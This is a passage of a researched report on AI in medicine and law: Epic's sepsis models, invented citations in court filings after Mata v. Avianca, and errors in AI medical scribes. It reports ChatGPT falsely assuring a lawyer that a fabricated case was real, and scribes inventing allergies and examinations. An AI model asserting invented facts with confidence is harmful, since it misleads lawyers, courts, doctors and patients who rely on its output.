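Part of the drop occurred simply because the record contains less information of any kind early in a stay. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further. Doctors order lactate tests for some patients who turn out not to have sepsis, so an order does not prove that they had recognised it. Even so, in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had taken one of these steps before the patient met the criteria, which left the model little opportunity to warn them first.

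### The revised model, 2022 to 2026

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The criticism therefore did not prompt the revision, though the new version addressed several of the problems. It uses the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients.

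The first large independent test came more than three years later. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model, which ran silently on the same patients. This time the results supported the company's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. When the researchers counted only the time before clinicians acted, the new model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

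The results still differed widely between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. At Michigan, the researchers left out 30% of sepsis cases because the patients became septic within that hour, before they had a blood count.

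Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients for almost six months in 2024, but clinicians did not see the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under a definition based on SEP-1 and 0.85 under the CDC's definition.

The high AUC partly reflects the mix of patients in the study. About two thirds went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily distinguish most of them from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The table shows what the alerts would mean for 100 patients in each group, alongside the original model's results at Michigan.

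| Per 100 patients | Original model, Michigan | Revised model, all patients | Revised model, admitted from emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have sepsis | 6.6 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| Set off an alert | 18.1 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Correct alerts | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Missed cases | 4.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

The comparison is rough because the hospitals and definitions differ, and because Dutta's team chose its thresholds after seeing the results. The revised model misses a much smaller share of cases, but most of its alerts are still false. With the same threshold for all patients, about one alert in nine is correct, which is similar to before.

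The Massachusetts researchers also repeated Kamran's test and reported no significant loss of accuracy before treatment. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to records, also requires a culture and antibiotics, so neither 2026 study could count the patients an alert could help most, those whose sepsis nobody ever suspected.

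By August 2025, before these results came out, 731 hospitals were already using the revised model. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study. Neither 2026 study measured whether the revised model saves lives.

### TREWS: a study of a model in use

Researchers at Johns Hopkins did try to measure that for another model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), by following it for two years at five hospitals while doctors and nurses were using it. It identified 82% of sepsis cases, and staff evaluated 89% of its alerts. According to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, patients received treatment nearly two hours sooner.

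The study did not randomise patients or hospitals, so it does not establish that the algorithm caused the fall in deaths, as the headline implies. All the patients were in hospitals with TREWS, and the study compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed that quickly. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but records do not capture everything a doctor sees at the bedside. Doctors may have confirmed alerts faster when the sepsis was obvious or the ward was well staffed, and those patients might have done better anyway.

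The study does show that clinicians will respond to a sepsis model in ordinary practice, and that a prompt response is associated with better survival. Measuring how many deaths TREWS prevents would require a randomised trial. A health system could run one while introducing the model by randomly choosing which wards get it first.

### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals to measure how many test their predictive models. Their results, published in 2025, appear in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of the hospitals surveyed, 65% used predictive models or other AI. Of those, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data, which is about 40% of all the hospitals surveyed, and 44% had tested for bias. The hospitals reported their own practices, and one that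 had tested a single model thoroughly could count the same as one that had briefly checked several.

Nearly four in five of the hospitals that used predictive models had models from their records supplier, and 24% used only those. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, which makes sense because building and testing need the same skills. To repeat the Michigan study, a hospital needs people who can extract thousands of records, decide which patients really had sepsis and work out when it began. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger hospital systems also tested more often. Nong said that rural hospitals and others with fewer resources were buying products designed for patients who might be very different from their own.

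More recently, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, and the research company KLAS surveyed just 25 executives. Of these, 23 (92%) said their organisations evaluate other companies' AI tools before using them. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that their methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots, and that only 11 of the 25 had somewhere to test a product. Some said that testing was difficult when the AI was embedded in a supplier's platform, as Epic's model is. UPMC also used the announcement of the results to promote its own testing platform. The survey covered AI of all kinds, most often tools for clinical documentation, so it cannot show whether hospitals have become better at checking sepsis models since 2023.

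### Disclosure and FDA review in 2026

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required suppliers of certified records software to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they provide. These include who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how it was validated and how well it performs. Suppliers also have to manage the tool's risks. The rule does not require an independent test, so suppliers can comply using their own results. But a hospital that reads the validation details could notice, for instance, that the maker had defined sepsis by billing codes.

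Both requirements are about to end. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, which takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying records software. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the disclosures about AI.

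Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a personal site, sets out ONC's reasons. The agency found that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some commenters pointed out that the disclosures mainly helped the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not doctors in the middle of a shift. This is a good answer to ONC's first reason, since Singh's committee at Michigan was that kind of reader.

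The FDA reviews only some of this software. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude programs that support a clinician's decision, if they meet four criteria. Two of these are that the program must not analyse medical images or signals, and that the clinician must be able to review the basis for its recommendation independently. A doctor who has to act within minutes may not have time for that, so the FDA treats urgent warnings more strictly.

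In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on these criteria. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against some programs that give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that this leniency does not cover software that predicts a time-critical event. CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, lists sepsis alerts among its examples of software that still counts as a device.

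The FDA still claims authority over software like Epic's, but hundreds of hospitals had adopted the original model by 2021, and the Michigan researchers gave “loose federal regulations” as one reason. Many other prediction tools in the records system fall outside FDA review. From 28 December, a hospital that wants to know how a supplier tested one of them will have to ask, and Nonalgorithmic advises writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract. A large health system can probably insist on that and check the answers against its own patients, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and often has nobody on staff who could do the checking.

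## Lawyers and chatbots: invented citations in court filings

A chatbot's legal citations are much easier to check than a sepsis model. A lawyer can find out whether a court case exists by looking it up, which takes about a minute and is often free. Yet lawyers have filed hundreds of documents containing cases, quotations or arguments that AI made up. The first example to attract wide attention came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over an injured knee.

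### Mata v. Avianca, 2023

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the federal court there to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in an international treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline.

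Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had learned about ChatGPT from his college-aged children and articles, according to a press report reproduced by Washington Courts. *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order, records that Schwartz assumed it was “like a super search engine”. He could start using ChatGPT without anyone at his firm deciding to adopt it, whereas a hospital has to buy a scanner or switch on a sepsis model.

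Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. It produced general supporting statements but cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT invented some. Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

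Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce them, and he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had tried and failed to find one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get, and that he "just never thought it could be made up."

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case was real and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal research services. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In his first affidavit, he suggested that the answer had misled him before he gave the cases to the court. He later said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake.

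Under Rule 11 of the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies having made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In June 2023 Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. He objected that they had not checked the cases and had stood by them after the other side and the court questioned them. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

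Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis loaded its text into their databases and linked its citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within a few days, they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

### How a chatbot invents a case

A hallucination is content that a generative AI system invents and presents as fact. AI scribes can produce hallucinations in medical notes too. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. Because that text includes many court opinions, the model can reproduce their form: two parties' names, a volume and page number, a panel of judges and a ruling. Unless the model is connected to a search tool, nothing in this process checks whether the case exists. When a user asks for cases that support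 an argument, the model is likely to produce them even if no court has ever accepted the argument. Asking the model whether a case is real only runs the same process again. The blog Midwest Frontier AI points out that the model also doesn't keep a fixed copy of the fake opinion, so it would write a different version for the next person who asked. The text of *Varghese* is inconsistent, beginning with a widow's claim over a death and then describing a man who missed his flight because of overbooking.

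### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025 to find out how common the problem was. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had about 160 decisions by July of that year and 1,455 by May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

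The database generally includes decisions that find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries record a warning, and most do not involve a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026.

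Like the injury reports about TruDi, these numbers cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed. More entries could mean that more people were using AI, or that judges and opposing lawyers had become better at spotting fakes. *Handling Hallucinations* calls it "somewhat chilling" that the public sees only the cases that were caught and that a court reported.

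The number of decisions per quarter fell in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. Subtracting the 1,390 decisions from 2026 leaves 944 from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only 712 in the database in late December 2025, so he evidently found more than 200 of the older decisions later. Judges may also have stopped writing about routine examples. Still, 117 decisions in more than half a quarter is low enough to suggest a real decline.

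### Which lawyers courts catch

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used the database to study 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%.

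Pfefferkorn did not compare these shares with the share of all court work that small firms do, and she notes that small and solo practices dominate the American profession. So the figures do not show that lawyers at small firms are more careless. But her explanation for the pattern is plausible. Small firms have heavy caseloads and little support, so they have more to gain from a tool that could save time. They also have fewer colleagues who might catch a mistake before it reaches the court. Schwartz's limited research subscription is consistent with this explanation.

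Only 34 of the 114 cases named a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, but Westlaw's AI tools appeared in six and LexisNexis's in three. Vaquill's later count is similar. Of the 117 entries that named a tool, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold specifically to lawyers.

### Research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal publishers offered tools that seemed to solve the problem of invented citations seen in *Mata*. The tools search a database of real cases and then give the model the relevant passages to write from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some publishers advertised the results as “hallucination-free” or said their products would “eliminate” or “avoid” hallucinations. AECL had given hospitals similar assurances about the Therac-25.

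In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues reported the first systematic test of these claims. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test, and reviewed each answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

The legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Lexis+ AI performed best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent a case, but the model can still misread a passage or cite a real case for a point it does not support.

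The publishers can fairly object to treating these figures as everyday error rates. The researchers designed the questions partly to expose weaknesses, so ordinary questions might produce fewer errors. Their definition of hallucination also covers any incorrect statement, not just invented cases. They ran the tests in 2024, and the products have since changed. Even so, a single clear example would disprove the claim that a product is hallucination-free.

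More recent evidence suggests that the errors have become subtler. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test that Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, ran on AI-written briefs. The cases cited were real, but even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. Harvey has a commercial interest in the subject, but these results are unflattering to its industry.

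Courts have been unsympathetic to lawyers who trusted an AI tool because of its publisher's name. In April 2026, a lawyer admitted to a federal appeals court that he had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court warned that a reputable legal publisher's backing does not remove the risk.

### Why fines and firm policies have not ended it

By 2026, few lawyers could plausibly say they had never heard of hallucinations. The American Bar Association issued a formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024, and many courts published warnings. Penalties also grew. An Oregon court fined one lawyer $15,500 in December 2025, and an Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.

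Most penalties are much smaller. In Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a sum of money, and the median was $3,000. If a lawyer thought there was a 1 in 50 chance that a court would notice an unchecked citation and fine him that amount, the expected fine would be $60, less than most lawyers charge for an hour of checking. Publicity may worry him more. But a penalty of any size deters only lawyers who suspect an error, and a lawyer who has seen a tool give good answers for months may not suspect one.

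In several cases from 2026, invented material got past people who knew about the risk. In a Mississippi fee dispute between a lawyer and a municipality, both sides filed briefs with AI-created errors. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. Opposing lawyers often expose invented citations, as Avianca's did, but that safeguard is weaker when both sides depend on AI.

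In other cases, lawyers have trusted each other's work, as LoDuca did in 2023. A lawyer can make this mistake without using a chatbot. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with false AI-generated authorities. One was local counsel, a lawyer who files in his own court for colleagues based elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and spared him, as Law360 reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities had violated Rule 11, though it released one from further sanctions.

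One failure occurred at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware firm that had prepared carefully. Its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). Richard Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used Perplexity to help draft and condense arguments for a brief, but left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify them himself.

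In January 2026 the other side told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Rollo filed a correction the next day, but it only removed the quotation marks. The cases were real, but the brief still misdescribed them. In November the judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She did not require more training, because he had already taken several courses on AI ethics and led the firm's training.

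The judge also ruled that the firm's safeguards were a good enough reason not to hold it jointly responsible, whereas Castel had held Schwartz's firm jointly responsible. The firm's policy had called for the right check, but Rollo had not done it. The ruling sensibly rewards firms for training their staff, but it may also reduce the pressure on them to find out whether staff follow their policies.

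Judges also use sanctions to encourage honesty. In August 2026, in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves declined to sanction a lawyer at a small firm whose brief, drafted with an AI system called Strongsuit, argued for the wrong interpretation of terms in a patent. He had edited the draft out of order and missed a one-page section. The judge did not penalize him because he had disclosed the errors quickly and taken full responsibility, but she warned that another incident might lead to a penalty. The opposing lawyers had still wasted time replying to arguments he then withdrew. A federal prosecutor, by contrast, blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not mention that he had used AI. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be candid with the court.

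### Errors by judges

Judges have also issued orders with invented material. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order listed as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties to the case, and it cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record. It also attributed phrases to the law that are not in it.

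The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. The court replaced the order with a backdated version and called the inaccuracies “clerical”, but the new version still cited a case that does not exist. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity on an early draft, and that the draft had skipped his chambers' usual review. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a later order blocking the law and gave the case to another judge, as Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. The appeals court imposed no sanction.

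An invented fact can do more harm in a judge's order than in a lawyer's brief, because people have to obey the order. The harm also depends heavily on how willing the judge is to reconsider. In one case, the losing side's lawyers found the mistakes almost at once, but it took 15 months to move the case to a different judge.

### The case for using chatbots in court work

Most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI at work, according to an industry report that Hicks cites. In a survey from the summer of 2026, 96% of law students working at firms said they used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. The 2,334 decisions worldwide are few compared with use on that scale, even if many more errors went unnoticed. Charlotin has had to work around hallucinations himself, but he does not consider them a major problem and thinks the time saved is worth it.

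The argument is perhaps stronger for people without lawyers. They account for most of the American entries in the database, but many of them can't afford a lawyer, and without AI they might have filed a weaker argument or given up. Charlotin considers AI a boost for access to justice. Pfefferkorn is more troubled, because these people may damage their own cases by trusting a tool they have little training to question. The database can't show whether AI helps them overall, because it leaves out those who made a sound argument with a chatbot's help. People without lawyers aren't subject to professional discipline, so better tools and easier checking are likely to help them more than sanctions.

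Checking whether a case exists is already easy. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free lookup page and a service for software developers that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Schwartz knew in 2023 that such free sites existed. A lawyer who spent half a minute on each citation could look up 20 in ten minutes, which is little time compared with the hours of drafting a chatbot saves.

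The lookup would have exposed *Varghese*, but not Rollo's misdescribed cases. Hicks notes that someone still has to read a case to know whether it supports the argument, and that checking whether a later court has overturned it usually requires a paid service. Reading 20 opinions could take a day or more, and take up much of the time the chatbot saved. If wholly invented cases keep getting rarer, this slower reading will make up most of the work of checking a chatbot's output.

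## AI scribes in medicine: buying on the vendor's word, 2023 to 2026

An AI scribe's note is often harder to check than a chatbot's legal citation, which a lawyer can look up. A doctor who doubts a sentence in the note often has only her memory of the visit, or a recording that takes as long to play as the visit did. Health services have mostly relied on doctors to catch the mistakes. Public bodies in Ontario and England also put scribes on official lists based largely on the makers' claims.

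### From speech to note

A scribe runs on a phone or computer in the consulting room. It records the conversation, and speech recognition software transcribes it. A language model then selects what is medically relevant and arranges it under the usual headings, such as main complaint, history, assessment and plan. The model can leave out small talk and connect chest pain mentioned at the start of a visit with breathlessness mentioned five minutes later. The doctor is supposed to read, correct and sign the draft.

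Errors can enter at every step. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026 and checked the resulting 565 notes against the transcripts. None of the consultations involved a real patient. Most were existing research recordings, and the team wrote the rest.

Some of the errors look like misheard words. In one note, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine. Other errors arose because a language model tends to fill a gap with something plausible. When a patient's name was inaudible, it appeared in the note as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. In a consultation about chest pain, the answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and an aspirin allergy was recorded in the note. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

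The scribes also changed the status of real information, as when one note recorded a heart tracing as done although the patient still had to arrange it with reception. Two of the three products described physical examinations that supposedly took place during telephone calls. Omissions were common too. One doctor told a patient that it was probably gastroenteritis, but the note gave the advice without the diagnosis. A scribe can't record what nobody says aloud, such as a swelling that the doctor feels but does not mention.

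At least one confirmed error appeared in 31% of the notes. The figure falls to 25% without invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might avoid. But the error rate depends heavily on how strict the checking is. Fox's team used one AI model to find possible errors, then used the same model and one from another company to try to refute the more important ones. A third model settled disagreements. In a sample of notes, the share found to have an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on which models did this checking and what instructions they were given. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they checked, but they also thought all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were real. The count of confirmed errors may therefore be too low, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible mistake. Either way, a hospital can't compare two vendors'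 error rates unless both counted errors in the same way.

### Relief from paperwork

Doctors adopted AI scribes quickly. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, 7,260 physicians used them in more than 2.5 million visits in the 14 months to December 2024, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026). Mass General Brigham began with 18 physicians in July 2023 and had given more than 3,000 access by the spring of 2025. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the share of the health system's physicians who used a scribe had reached 70% by 2026.

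In Canada, a national programme offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year licence for an AI scribe. More than 6,000 registered within two days and more than 10,000 within two weeks, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting on AI in Canadian health care.

Doctors wanted AI scribes for their own relief, whereas mammography clinics had mostly waited for Medicare to pay before they used computer-aided detection. Electronic records had left many doctors typing during visits and finishing notes in the evening, and surveys linked this work to burnout. Taylor Anderson, a physician who studies scribes, told Federal Practitioner that all major health organisations were either using them or under “enormous pressure” from clinicians to do so.

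The financial case for scribes rests partly on keeping doctors from leaving. One study estimated that a scribe added about $3,044 a year in revenue per physician, roughly enough to cover its cost. Replacing a primary care physician who burns out and leaves costs $500,000 or more. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, told Medical Economics that if his hospital turned its scribes off, "we might lose a fair number of doctors".

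Wachter also thinks note-taking was a sensible place for medicine to start with generative AI, because a mistake in a note is less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis. This is generally true for the doctor who was in the room, but less so for a colleague who reads the note a year later and has no reason to doubt the allergy it lists.

### How Ontario scored its vendors

Ontario's government wanted to make it easier for doctors to buy a scribe, so its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, invited bids and approved 20 vendors. Doctors could buy from these vendors starting in April 2025, but they could still choose a product that was not on the list. The province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined the process in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

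The first stage relied on self-attestation, in which a vendor signs a statement that it meets a requirement and the buyer accepts this without supporting documents. Vendors attested, for example, that they had security controls and that their products wrote comprehensive notes. Those that did moved on to a second stage, in which evaluators awarded points.

| Criterion in the second stage | Maximum points | Average for approved vendors |
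|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| General security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note templates, languages and other clinical features | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Outside audit of security | 20 | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
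| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

The accuracy of a vendor's notes counted for 4% of the points, and its presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor could earn more than twice as many points for accepting the contract unchanged as for accuracy.

Vendors needed 371 points to pass, and no single criterion had a minimum. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could still pass by earning 73% of the remaining 510 points. The average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if evaluators had given it zero for accuracy. Even a vendor with zero for accuracy, bias and every security item could have earned up to 407. But a vendor with zero for presence in Ontario would have needed a perfect score on everything else to reach 371.

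A province may reasonably prefer local suppliers because they can provide support and create jobs. It is harder to justify a system that lets a vendor make up for inaccurate notes far more easily than for having a head office outside the province.

Supply Ontario rejected Spence's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying the weighting was appropriate if the mandatory first stage was also counted. That defense is weak because vendors only had to state that they complied with the first stage, and nobody checked. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future.

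### What the test notes contained

To score accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits. The vendors ran them through their products and sent back the notes, which medical professionals assessed. All 20 approved products made errors.

Nine of the 20 products invented content. Some notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned, and one reported “no masses found” although nobody had discussed masses. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both.

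These are counts of products, not error rates. A single unclear drug name could account for most of the 12 products that got a drug wrong, and two recordings are too few to show how often a product fails in ordinary use. But vendors had a strong incentive to submit good notes, and they produced them out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they could have run a recording several times and chosen the best result, an advantage ordinary users do not have.

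The checks on security were no stricter. Vendors could submit outside audits and other security documents or give a date by which they would have them. Eleven of the 20 supplied no outside audit or certification, and five supplied no assessments of threats and privacy risks. All of them declared that they kept the necessary documents. Supply Ontario accepted vendors' word that they stored patients' data in Canada. It asked them to describe their controls against bias but did not ask for test results.

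Doctors could easily have taken approval to mean more than this. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto family doctors who use scribes, write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that physicians were told the approved products met “provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage”. Physicians relied on the province, which had relied on the vendors' own statements. Raza and Spithoff consider the reliance on those statements a more important finding than the hallucinations. They also mention that journalists later caught one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

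### The replies to the audit

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, said the errors had occurred only in testing and not in "operational use with doctors". CJME reported that he also said medical practitioners always review the notes before making a decision, and that scribes were saving doctors five to seven hours a week. The errors did come from tests before approval, and no patient was involved, but the province approved the products that made them. Spence said her own doctor was already using a scribe, and she had asked the doctor to check the transcript.

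She reported no case in which a scribe's error harmed a patient, but she was auditing purchasing and did not look for such cases. They would be hard to find, because a doctor who acts on a false statement in a note may never learn that it was false.

Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, objected in CanHealth's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that the audit described products from 2024 and that newer ones are better. They probably are, because language models have improved so much since then. Fox's results show that scribes still invented drugs and examinations in 2026, though the three products in that study may not have been on Ontario's list. If products change this quickly, a single test at purchase is also weak evidence of how the version a doctor uses two years later will perform. Supply Ontario now requires an outside security audit every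 year but has not announced a yearly accuracy test.

Falk's stronger argument is that doctors will use AI for notes whatever the government does. He thinks the choice is between formal oversight and pushing doctors towards consumer tools that nobody manages. An incident in September 2024 supports him. An unapproved transcription tool belonging to a former hospital employee recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A list of products may well be better than no list, even if its safeguards are weak.

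Checking products more thoroughly does not have to take long. Canada's national programme drew on Ontario's work but had vendors demonstrate their products live. It had no difficulty attracting doctors. About 90% of clinicians in an independent evaluation found the scribes valuable, according to the C.D. Howe Institute.

Patients have less say in this. A participant at the institute's meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient because the patient did not want a scribe. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) think the risks are significant and urge patients to refuse anyway. But most patients who are asked agree, and in an American trial, fewer than 10% declined.

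### How much time scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) was one of the first randomised trials of AI scribes. For two months, it assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla or their usual way of working. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing each note than the control group, while DAX made no significant difference.

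In the trial's Nabla group, the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the trial counted all visits, and physicians used the scribes in only about a third of them, so the saving when they used one may have been larger.

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied a much bigger group over more than two years. Of the 8,581 clinicians, who worked at five American academic health systems, 1,809 adopted a scribe. In an eight-hour session, adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation than they otherwise would have, a fall of about 10%. Their total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes, or 3%. They saw half a patient more per week and spent as much time on records outside working hours as before.

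The study was not randomised. The researchers compared the change in adopters' working time with the change for colleagues without a scribe, which accounts for lasting differences between the two groups but not for every other influence. The result for documentation time is close to the trial's, so 10% is a reasonable estimate of the change for the average user.

These savings are far smaller than those doctors had heard about. OntarioMD, which is a subsidiary of the province's medical association and helped design the purchasing process, had reported that scribes cut paperwork time by 70 to 90%, according to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. At 16 minutes per eight hours, a doctor saves about 80 minutes in a 40-hour week, compared with Crawford's five to seven hours.

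Frequent users may come closer to his figure. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, clinicians who used a scribe for more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time. That would be about four hours a week. But only 32% of adopters used one that often, and their work may have suited it best.

### Burnout

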